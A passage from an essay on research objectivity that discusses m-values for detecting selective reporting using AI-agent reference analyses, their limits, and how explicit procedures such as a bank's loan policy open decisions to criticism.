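The researchers applied this to 897 analyses that the human teams had reported on the immigration question. They compared *z-statistics*, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. By convention, a result is significant if its z-statistic is below −1.96 or above 1.96. Of the human analyses, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, almost three times the share expected from random picks. Of the significant human analyses, 40 per cent did, compared with 16.7 per cent of the agents' significant analyses. Building the reference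 set cost about $100, very little compared with the work of dozens of research teams.

Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting, and they may be right. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, so some human results may look extreme only because the agents' collection was incomplete.

The m-value always depends on the method used to sample the analyses. In the example with 1,000 analyses, suppose that 100 measure immigration by arrivals and that these include all 15 of the extreme ones. If 500 had used arrivals, with the same share of them extreme, 75 analyses would have given a result at least as high as the reported one. The m-value would then be 0.15 instead of 0.03, although the claim and the data would be the same. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and want researchers to publish the agents,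 prompts and review criteria they used. When they rebuilt the collection with another company's model, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93 per cent of the human analyses. That is reassuring, although the two language models may share the same tendencies.

A low m-value also doesn't show that an analysis is wrong. If most analysts make the same mistake, one who avoids it will get an unusual result. A high m-value doesn't rule out selective reporting either. In the immigration study, the middle 95 per cent of z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. A researcher who searched for a positive result and reported a z-statistic of 2.5 would have a significant finding and an m-value above 0.05, even though most of the analyses gave negative estimates.

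For a question this contested, the range of results is more informative than any single m-value. Measured in effect sizes, the range was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own margin of error, so a reader who saw only one of these reports would have badly underestimated the uncertainty.

### What explicit steps do secure

An explicit procedure gives critics something definite to dispute. In the bank's comparison of two systems, they can work out that A scores higher only if repayment counts for more than about 56 per cent of the total, and then ask the bank why repayment should count for that much. If the bank had announced only that its experts preferred A, critics would have had to challenge the experts' reputation.

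Criticism of explicit steps can change how an organisation works. When the Army Corps of Engineers had to justify its projects with cost-benefit calculations, railway and electricity companies sent representatives to the hearings, where they made the Corps explain how it had estimated future freight and what interest rates it had assumed. Porter notes that the companies won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend decisions that rested on its own discretion. After conflicts like the one over the Kings River, the government moved towards uniform methods. Helen Longino calls a method objective "to the degree that it permits transformative criticism", meaning criticism that changes what people do. By that standard, writing down the steps helps, but the bank also has to respond when someone finds a bad one.

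Steps can be explicit without being open to this kind of criticism. A language model's weights specify every multiplication that leads to a refusal, and anyone who has the weights, a fixed seed and the right software can repeat them. That is nearly all Hanna's effective method requires. Yet no line in the model sets how much a surname matters. The 40 per cent limit is much cruder, but a critic can find it, ask where it came from and propose another.

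AI agents can make research easier to criticise. Human analysts rarely write down the models they tried and dropped, but an agent can easily log them all. This helps only if the published log covers every run. A researcher could run ten agents and publish only one log, and every step in it would still be genuine. To prevent this, a journal could run the agents on its own servers, where it can count the attempts.

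Once the loan applicant has the policy and the program, she can see that the bank divides her debt payments by her income after tax, which the written policy never specifies. She can argue that "income" usually means income before tax, which would lower her ratio to 38 per cent. The bank could reasonably reply that people repay loans out of what is left after tax.
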